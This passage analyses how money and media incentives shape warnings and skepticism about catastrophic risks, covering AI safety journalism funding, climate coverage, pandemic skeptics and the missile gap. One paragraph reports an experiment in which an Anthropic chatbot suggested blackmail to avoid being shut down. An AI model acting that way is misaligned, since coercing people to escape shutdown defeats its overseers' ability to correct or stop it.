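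The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock's hands at seven minutes to midnight largely because it looked good. Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board decides the time, in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates. They discuss nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI, then agree on a setting without using a formula. The seconds can't be converted into a probability. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, twelve times as far away as in 2026, but this doesn't mean the Bulletin thinks the danger is now twelve times as great.

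The annual Doomsday Clock announcement gives journalists a simple number, a striking image and a date on which to report them. This gives the Bulletin a reason to move the hand forward, since "closest ever" makes a better headline than "no change". It has not moved the hand away from midnight since 2010, but it left the clock alone in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which a group interested only in headlines would probably not have done. A board that sincerely believed the world was becoming more dangerous could have made all the same decisions.

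In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Doomsday Clock a propaganda stunt and pointed out that it was farther from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007. Part of the explanation is that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the clock, began to count climate change in 2007, so the two settings don't measure quite the same thing. This also makes the clock a poor guide to whether the world has become safer over the decades.

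The Bulletin answers that the clock is not a forecast, and compares its work to that of a doctor who studies test results and symptoms before making a diagnosis. It says that the clock reflects longer trends, and that the 1962 missile crisis was over within weeks, before anyone had reset the clock. In 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, the Bulletin moved the clock back to 12 minutes to midnight.

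This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the clock as a probability. But a patient's outcome can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong, while no event in the coming year could show that the Bulletin should have chosen 170 seconds instead of 85. The board can therefore move the hand in either direction without the risk of being shown wrong, which an economic forecaster takes with every prediction.

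## Books, sponsored videos and grant-funded journalism

A publisher can make a book's warning more frightening without changing the estimate inside. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote a book about the dangers of new technology that gave civilization on Earth no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. His title was *Our Final Century?* Rees has often told audiences that his British publisher removed the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, which suggests a much nearer end than his estimate did.

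Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, and his wife Anne also wanted a different title for their 1968 book, *Population, Resources, and Environment*. It came out as *The Population Bomb*, with only Paul's name on the cover because the publisher wanted a single author. It opened by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold about two million copies. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted, but many readers had bought the book before anyone could check the prediction. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the book's worst flaw may have been too much optimism about the future.

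Ehrlich was already lecturing about overpopulation when David Brower, head of the environmental group the Sierra Club, encouraged him to write the book, so the contract didn't create his alarm. The same is true of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He had made its central claim in TIME in March 2023, two and a half years before it came out. Rees's fifty-fifty figure, however, became known through his book, so the public record doesn't show whether he had settled on it before he had a publisher.

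Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) became a bestseller without estimating how likely nuclear war is. Jacobsen, an American journalist, describes minute by minute how a single North Korean missile leads to a war that destroys civilization in little more than an hour. She argues that such a war could happen. A reader may well finish the book thinking nuclear war more probable, but critics have no stated figure to call inflated.

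In the Rees and Ehrlich cases, publishers gave the books more alarming titles than the authors had chosen. But the four cases can't show that publishers prefer alarming manuscripts to calm ones, because all four are alarming books that succeeded. Publishers buy skeptical books too, and testing for a preference would require the proposals they turned down. Publishers also rarely release full sales figures, so it is hard to say what most of these books earned or where the money went.

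### Paying creators to cover AI

Some groups that want the public to worry about AI pay to reach established creators' audiences online. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, which got 1.8 million.

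Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, though he takes the opposite view seriously. The sponsorship therefore brought a warning to a large audience even though Green didn't adopt the sponsor's estimate. The newspaper didn't report the fee or whether ControlAI could approve the script.

The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks in 2026, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. It had a more explicit requirement: 60% of their content during the fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society. The rule didn't formally require any particular conclusion, and a fellow could satisfy it with videos about workplace automation that never mentioned extinction. But the fellows also attended an event in Berkeley where speakers advised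 them on how to talk about AI catastrophe, which could change what they believed as well as what they covered. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't name the fellowship's funder.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects since it opened a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Industry groups pay creators as well.

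Creators can also become more alarming without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is one video with no control group, and in the Upworthy experiments words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks. But Spartz drew a lesson from it and has since moved toward stories about how AI might take over the world.

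### How the Tarbell Center spends its money

The largest known program of this kind in journalism belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022. It is the source of the grant that NPR announced in October 2026. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders:

| Funder | Amount | Share |
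|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven others | about $39,000 | under 1% |

Most of the money is recent. The newsletter amuse on X, a fierce critic of Tarbell, uses the same database to break Coefficient's total into $999,000 in 2023, about $5.3 million over the next two years and $16.8 million in February 2026. The last award is nearly two thirds of the total on Manifund's list.

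Tallinn and Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, were both early investors in Anthropic. About 97% of Tarbell's recorded funding therefore comes, directly or indirectly, from people who have had a financial interest in a company its reporters cover. Tarbell has shown some willingness to turn down money, though on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive at one of Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

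Tarbell's main program is a one-year fellowship, with three months of training and then nine months as a newsroom reporter. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. In 2025, the stipend was at most $70,000. Fellows have worked at outlets including Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and NBC News. The program took seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and amuse on X counts 21 new fellows in September 2026.

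Tarbell also gives freelancers and staff reporters $1,000 to $20,000 for individual projects, as Roush (2026) noted in June in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*. In October, Tarbell announced a fund for whole newsrooms and shows. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported that the fund would spend $10 million by the end of 2027. The first awards were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton are making with NPR.

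*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the new fund's priorities, which include investigations of leading AI companies, lobbying, jobs, AI in China and AI's "transformative potential". A newsroom could win a grant for any of these without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Donors support reporting on other catastrophic risks in the same way. CNN announced in June 2026 that a partnership involving the Outrider Foundation was supporting its new reporter on national security and nuclear threats, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*. CNN said it kept full editorial control.

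### Choosing reporters without dictating stories

Tarbell makes the same promise. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes one firewall between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the parent company of The Verge, who confirmed that fellows answer to editors at their host newsroom. No one in these accounts claims that Tarbell ordered a story or changed a sentence.

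Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and media, thinks this defense misses the point because Tarbell exerts its influence when it picks the fellows. Because of the same selection effect, a funder that chose only reporters who already took AI risk seriously could change what newspapers print without interfering in the reporters' work.

A 2025 fundraising appeal from the Tarbell Center gives the objection some support. It listed reasons why newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency, including journalists' skepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or pose risks on a societal scale. Tarbell attributed this skepticism largely to how few journalists had studied the evidence. It hoped that reporting on AI would become at least as urgent as reporting on climate change.

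Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not on ideology. But if its staff believe skepticism usually comes from not knowing the evidence, they could in good faith mark down a skeptical applicant for poor understanding. No public evidence shows whether this happens. The host newsroom also interviews fellowship candidates, so an editor with different views has some chance to correct for such a bias.

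The writer behind the X account amuse claims to have seen the bias first-hand. He applied for a Tarbell reporting grant and asked journalists he knew to apply too. He says Tarbell rejected him and every applicant he knew who was favorable or neutral toward AI. He doesn't say how many there were, or what share of all applicants Tarbell accepts. If Tarbell funded one applicant in ten regardless of their views, five applicants would all be rejected 59% of the time. He had also spent months attacking the movement that funds Tarbell, which might have counted against him whatever his views on AI.

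Transformer, which Tarbell owns, says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and a chance that this would bring large risks. Transformer doesn't claim to know how likely either is. This is a view about what deserves coverage, and someone with a p(doom) of 1% could hold it as easily as someone with a p(doom) of 90%.

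### What readers learn about the funding

The clearest failure of disclosure was in an NBC News article from the fall of 2025, which reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article after OpenAI complained privately.

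OpenAI objected to the story's funding but doesn't seem to have disputed its facts. Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. That is a fair defense of the story, but NBC should have disclosed the connection before OpenAI pointed it out. The institute's $150,000 is a small part of Tarbell's income, so the institute probably had little influence over the fellowship, and NBC could have said that too.

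Tarbell discloses every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose what they receive. According to amuse on X, Crosson told Fox News in August 2026 that host outlets must disclose the fellowship on reporters' author pages. The newsletter objects that few readers visit those pages, and that those who do still won't learn whether an expert quoted in the story works for an organization with the same donors. Two outlets might then seem to have reached the same view independently when the reporters and the expert all depend on Coefficient for funding. The objection is reasonable, although shared funding alone doesn't show that the expert is wrong or that the reporters chose him because of who funds him.

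A few people also fill several roles. Creative Writing News names Newton among the journalists who judge Tarbell's individual grants. Tarbell's separate fund for newsrooms later gave his show $480,000, though there is no evidence that he took part in that decision. Another judge, Timothy B. Lee, edits the newsletter Understanding AI, and Tarbell paid one of its reporters until Lee hired him directly. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* disclosed this to subscribers when Lee made the hire.

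### Funded and unfunded coverage

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples were mostly of present harms, such as deepfakes, cheating, data centers' energy use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. It also found a handful of stories about AI's benefits. Tani adds that some fellows' scoops were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which donors protecting their shares would be unlikely to request.

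The review had no comparison group, and safety and regulation may be among the most frequent topics for every reporter on the AI beat. The Washington Examiner's point about the amount of coverage is stronger. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, reportedly for budget reasons. Outside money may let a newsroom publish stories it would otherwise have dropped, even if an unfunded reporter would have written each one the same way.

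The closest thing to a comparison between Tarbell journalists and others comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety organization and has been interviewed by several of them. He found that they were better prepared than the average journalist who contacted him and that their articles had fewer errors. He said he didn't mean that they agreed with him more often. He kept no count, and he was explaining why he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

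No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of funded and unfunded coverage. Tarbell's work test for fellowship applicants could make a good one possible. Researchers could compare the stories that applicants who barely passed and those who barely failed wrote over the next two years. The two groups should have held similar views when they applied, so a later difference in how often they warned of catastrophe would suggest that the fellowship affected coverage. Detecting bias in the choice of fellows would require a different test, in which graders scored the same applications with the applicants' opinions about AI removed.

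## What skeptics of catastrophe gain

If the Rolodex hypothesis is right and reporters call people they know to hold extreme views, dissenters get the most attention where there are few of them. A contrarian skeptic, someone publicly known for arguing that a widely discussed catastrophic risk is exaggerated, can therefore get more attention than an equally qualified person who shares the majority view.

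Suppose 97 of the 100 researchers in a field think a danger is serious and three think it is nonsense. If every article quotes one person from each side, each dissenter appears about 32 times as often as each researcher in the majority. With a fourth dissenter, the first three would each appear a quarter less often, just as extra competitors reduce the prize in the publicity model of economic forecasting.

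Dissent can also appeal to readers, because some want to hear that they can stop worrying and others enjoy learning that experts were wrong. "Wrong" was among the most common negative words in Upworthy's headlines, so a debunking may attract clicks as bad news does. A warning might also lead to rules or spending that some businesses and political groups dislike, which gives them a reason to fund efforts to cast doubt on it.

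### Climate contrarians in the news

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often the press named 386 climate contrarians and the 386 scientists whose climate papers had the most citations. The contrarians had spoken at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science; led the writing of a report intended to rival the United Nations climate panel's; or been profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The study searched about 100,000 articles, published up to 2016, for all the names.

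Only 224 of the contrarians had any papers in the scientific database, so Petersen and his colleagues also compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists.

| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
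| 224 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The contrarians' 49% lead in the first row comes mainly from politicians, business people and other non-scientists who appeared on blogs and in smaller outlets. In the mainstream press the two groups were level, and when only published researchers are counted, the scientists led there by 38%. (The paper gives the difference in the third row as 1%, but it is about 5% when calculated from the paper's own counts.) Even in the last row, the contrarians got more coverage than you would expect from their standing in the field, since the scientists had 7.6 times as many citations but only 1.4 times as many mainstream articles.

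The comparison is seriously flawed because of how the names were chosen. DeSmog profiles people largely because they speak in public, while a scientist can collect thousands of citations without ever talking to a reporter. In an *Addendum* (2020), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling accepted that it would be "tautological" to use these groups to show that contrarians are more visible, and said they weren't trying to measure the effect of being a contrarian. They had also counted every mention equally, so an article exposing someone's errors added as much to the total as a friendly interview.

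Westerling drew a stronger conclusion for the public in UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, where he accused the media of balancing experts with "a relative handful of non-experts". The university also reported that about half of mainstream visibility goes to deniers. That figure covers only 772 selected people, so it is weak evidence about climate coverage as a whole, most of which may quote neither group.

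*Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, sampled coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Each reporter may have been following a sensible rule about fairness, but readers would have come away thinking that scientists were evenly divided.

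This lesson is harder to apply to AI. Giving skeptics equal space misleads readers about global warming because nearly all experts agree that people are causing it. Experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction, so nobody can say how to divide the coverage fairly.

### What prominent skeptics argue

The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that people overrate the danger of major war. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he lists 20 things a terrorist group would have to get right to build and explode a nuclear bomb, from acquiring the material to moving the device to its target. Even with a 50% chance of success at each step, which he considers generous, the plan would work about once in a million attempts.

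The result depends heavily on that 50%. At 90% per step, the plan would work about 12% of the time. A group that had already completed ten steps would also have shown skills that made the next ten easier. Still, Mueller states his assumptions clearly enough for critics to change them, and many people who warn of nuclear terrorism have not.

Mueller spent much of his career at Ohio State University and is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a smaller military role for the United States. Cato gives him a platform and gains a scholar who supports its case. But he published his book on the decline of major war in 1989, long before the terrorism debate in which Cato promoted his work, so the affiliation more likely followed from his views than shaped them.

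Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, accepts that people are warming the planet. In *False Alarm* (2020) he argues that the damage will be modest compared with the income of a much richer future world, and that very rapid cuts in emissions would cost more than they save. He would rather spend the money on energy research, adaptation and health. Critics reply that he gives too little weight to the chance of severe warming, which could account for most of the expected harm even if it is unlikely.

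Lomborg has had bestselling books, newspaper columns around the world and his own think tank. But when the Australian government offered A$4 million in 2015 for a research center linked to him at the University of Western Australia, staff and students protested over his views, and the university gave up the money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) largely about products that don't work, such as software marketed as able to predict how well job applicants will perform. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools. That would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. They also think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no similar past events or accepted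 theory to base them on. The same objection applies to confident low estimates, such as 0.01%.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a mixture of technologies, that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that predictions of doom help sell the products by exaggerating their power. They want the public to focus instead on surveillance, worse jobs and biased decisions.

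Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One of its usual premises is that such talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on current problems. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this defense comes partly from an interested party.)

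Swoboda and his colleagues also point out that critics of AI extinction risk appear often in interviews, opinion pieces and social media but have published hardly any rigorous academic work on it. We would expect this if the press rewards skeptical quotes while few funders pay for skeptical research. It could equally be that researchers who find the idea fanciful don't want to spend a year writing about it.

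These authors earn some of the same rewards as the people they criticize, including book sales, speaking invitations and prestige. TIME's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI included Narayanan, Kapoor and Bender, as well as Yudkowsky. But Bender and Hanna attack AI companies so fiercely that those companies are unlikely to fund them.

### What the AI industry paid for

The companies and their investors have also spent heavily to oppose regulation, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). It began in August 2025 and supports light national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are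 also among its largest donors.

The group announced commitments of $140 million and spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. It works through affiliates, including American Mission, which supports Republican candidates. Another affiliate, Think Big, spent over $8 million against the Democrat Alex Bores, according to federal records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Building the Future, a new committee with close links to the network, put $4.8 million into a South Carolina Senate race in the last weeks of the campaign, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, but its candidate lost.

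In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta had announced separate plans for state elections, putting $20 million into a committee in California and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project.

Little of this money seems to have rewarded anyone for a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, and some wouldn't mention AI. Advertisements on those subjects didn't benefit researchers who thought extinction was unlikely.

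The candidates didn't reliably repeat the industry's message, either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries, said after the election that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida with more than $2 million in advertisements, endorsed state regulation. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

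Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, says it spent more than $63 million, including about $15 million to support Bores. So supporters of stricter rules outspent Leading the Future in these elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not use the money for elections.

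By autumn, taking the industry's side could hurt a politician. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman had withdrawn a second planned gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

Payments to online creators come closer to buying a message. Marketing agencies offered some influencers thousands of dollars per video to support American AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The suggested scripts had them talk about AI while cooking or looking after children, and mention the need to stay ahead of China. Some creators refused. The scripts themselves promoted fear of a Chinese lead, and the article doesn't describe them as denying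 that AI could cause a catastrophe.

*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that more than 80 influencers on X had linked to a series of mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The links passed through a tracking address that the investigation connects to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship.

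The tracking links are good evidence that the posts were part of organized campaigns. They don't prove that every influencer took money, and they rarely reveal the client. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the government was right about selling chips to China, so ridicule of doomers was only part of what the sponsors wanted. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

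### The REPPARE project and pandemic risk

A clearer case of funding for skeptical research is REPPARE (Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness and Response agenda), a project at the University of Leeds. It argues that international agencies overstate pandemic risk to justify very large spending. Garrett Wallace Brown, a professor of global health policy, led it with David Bell, a public health physician formerly at the World Health Organization (WHO).

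The project ran from August 2023 to August 2025 with money from the Brownstone Institute, according to the University of Leeds' *Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda (REPPARE)*. Jeffrey Tucker, a libertarian writer, founded Brownstone in 2021 to oppose lockdowns and other compulsory measures against COVID-19. Bell is also a senior scholar there.

Brown and Bell's team checked the claims in reports by the WHO, the World Bank and a G20 expert panel against the sources those reports cited. *The current pandemic preparedness agenda risks equity and public health outcomes* (2026) reports that the WHO and the World Bank had proposed more than $31 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, plus over $10 billion for related work on animal and environmental health. REPPARE's *The cost of pandemic preparedness* compares the foreign aid this would need, about $10.5 billion a year,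 with the $2.4 billion in aid given for malaria in 2021 and the $1.1 billion for tuberculosis in 2022. Moving money from those diseases to pandemic preparedness could cause deaths even if it slightly reduced the chance of a pandemic.

REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) accepts that pandemics happen but says that better technology has increased the number of outbreaks people detect and report. Suppose 100 outbreaks occur every year and health services find 20 of them. If new tests raise that to 60, the official count triples while the danger stays the same, so anyone who takes the rising count as a rising threat will exaggerate the danger.

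The same report criticizes a model of future epidemic deaths produced by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has sold disease monitoring services. New Zealand's official inquiry into COVID-19 had received a summary of the model's results. Ginkgo would benefit if governments spent more on monitoring, so the side giving the higher estimate also had a financial interest.

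In its latest report, the G20 panel wrote that "pandemic risks continue to rise", for reasons including a more connected world, infections that jump from animals to people, and a growing likelihood of accidental or deliberate releases. The Brownstone Institute's *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) responded that REPPARE had found "quite the opposite".

A defender of the panel could accept the point about detection and still think the danger is large. Better tests can explain why the count of small outbreaks is rising, but that doesn't mean a very large one is unlikely. A disease that killed 30 million people once a century would kill 300,000 a year on average, yet it would not occur in most decades. Past outbreaks are also a poor guide to deliberate releases, because few people have had the ability to engineer a dangerous virus. Nearly all of the pandemic risk in Ord's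 estimates of existential catastrophe comes from engineered diseases, so his total barely changes if REPPARE is right about natural outbreaks.

The funding gave REPPARE's members some of the same benefits that grants give people who study catastrophic risk. At the project's halfway point, *REPPARE Progress* (REPPARE, 2024) listed a full-time researcher and a full-time doctoral student at Leeds and another full-time researcher at Ghent University in Belgium. Brownstone republished the team's work for readers likely to agree with it. According to Global Cause, a group of British MPs invited Brown and Bell to present their findings.

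REPPARE's researchers could have lost Brownstone's funding if they had reached a different result, because Brownstone had little reason to keep paying for evidence that the WHO was right. But Brownstone may have chosen researchers who already doubted the WHO's case. REPPARE's reports name their funder, so readers can take that into account. Anyone can also check whether a WHO citation supports the claim attached to it.

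### How the rewards compare

| Money | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | $351 million in 2025 | Research, salaries and training |
| Public First | over $63 million, by its own count, in the 2026 elections | Campaigns for stricter AI rules |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million in the 2026 elections | Campaigns for lighter AI rules |
| Meta's state committees | $65 million announced by February 2026 | State elections |

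Coefficient's grants in one year totaled more than six times what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. The grants also do more for individuals, because they pay people at safety organizations whose jobs depend on someone taking the risk seriously, while most campaign money goes to television stations and advertising firms. Among the skeptics described here, only REPPARE's staff had salaries that depended so directly on a funder with a position on the risk.

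AI companies could afford to outspend Coefficient many times over, and they already pay far more in wages. But they pay engineers to build AI regardless of how dangerous those engineers think it is, so the wages encourage skepticism about catastrophe only indirectly. People who work on AI every day have a reason to believe that it won't kill everyone.

Leading the Future's main donors have a more obvious financial motive than Moskovitz and Tuna. They have large investments in AI and could lose a great deal if strict rules reduced the industry's profits, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic is small relative to their wealth.

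Money for AI safety has also been available for longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, so it can't have caused the doubts in *AI Snake Oil* or *The AI Con*.

### Whether moderates get the least

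If editors want one terrified guest and one scornful one, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% may get fewer invitations than either. The study by Petersen and his colleagues can't show whether this happens, because it divided people into two groups with no middle group. Tetlock's finding that sought-after experts tended to be overconfident is more relevant, but he studied political and economic forecasts.

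A direct test would be to count how often the press quoted each researcher in the few years after they had all answered the same question about AI risk. If moderates were the least rewarded, the counts would be lowest for middling estimates and higher at both ends. The analysis would need to adjust for seniority and earlier fame, because reporters will call a Turing Award winner whatever estimate he gives.

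Even a clear result of that kind would apply only to the press. In the log-odds model, a foundation has the least reason to fund a modest project when the foundation's estimate of the risk is very high or very low. A hiring committee that prefers views close to its own would, in many fields, favor candidates with moderate estimates. Someone with a moderate estimate could therefore have a good career even if they made a poor television guest.

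Narayanan and Kapoor are a partial exception even in public debate. They expect AI to transform society, and they reject both imminent doom and the idea that the technology is worthless, yet *AI as Normal Technology* found a wide readership. The title may have helped, because calling AI "normal" was provocative in 2025.

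## The missile gap: military budgets and Soviet missile counts

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. Critics have made this charge about bioterrorism forecasts and p(doom) estimates, but it is usually hard to test because nobody learns the true figure. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an exception. At the time, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Army, Navy, Air Force, State Department and CIA all made written estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. Some of them wanted money for weapons and others didn't, and the CIA later worked out how many launchers the Soviets had.

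### The estimates of 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet threat "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960". Its report, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first director, recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years and the rest $25 billion, when the annual defense budget was $38 billion. The panel relied on the intelligence agencies for its view of Soviet forces, and complained that the agencies had "too few solid facts".

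A month later the agencies issued a joint forecast, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviets to have their first 10 missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought 500 were possible two or three years after that. The agencies knew of only four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had carried satellites. An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff objected that the ICBM tests hadn't properly begun.

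Between November 1958 and August 1959, the Soviets carried out 15 more missile tests, fewer than the 20 to 30 that American advisers had expected. The advisers concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. Several of them ran American missile programs and might have gained from the opposite conclusion.

The agencies then set out their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, joint documents in which any agency could record its dissent in a footnote. The table combines figures from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and notes for a CIA briefing in May 1961.

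| Date of estimate | Agency | Launchers by mid-1961 | By mid-1962 | By mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint range (Army and Navy favored the low end) | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
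| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

In February 1960, every agency's forecast of the Soviet missile count for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The agencies disagreed more about later years, and the disagreement grew. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was 1.8 times the Army and Navy's in February. By August, when the agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes, it was 3.5 times theirs.

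### How the high figures reached voters

Although these documents were secret, Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviets could destroy America's bombers and missiles on the ground. Senators Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy supported them, and all three sought the Democratic nomination for president in 1960. An employee of the NSA, the code-breaking agency, recalled in a memoir that the press said the Soviets had hundreds of launchers and that Kennedy made the gap a major campaign issue.

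The evidence for lower figures was much harder to publicize. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, defended the new estimates at a closed Senate hearing in January 1960. Johnson asked why the agencies had changed their "yardstick" since the year before, when the Secretary of Defense had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Dulles replied that they had better evidence. He couldn't explain much of it to the public without revealing how the CIA had obtained it.

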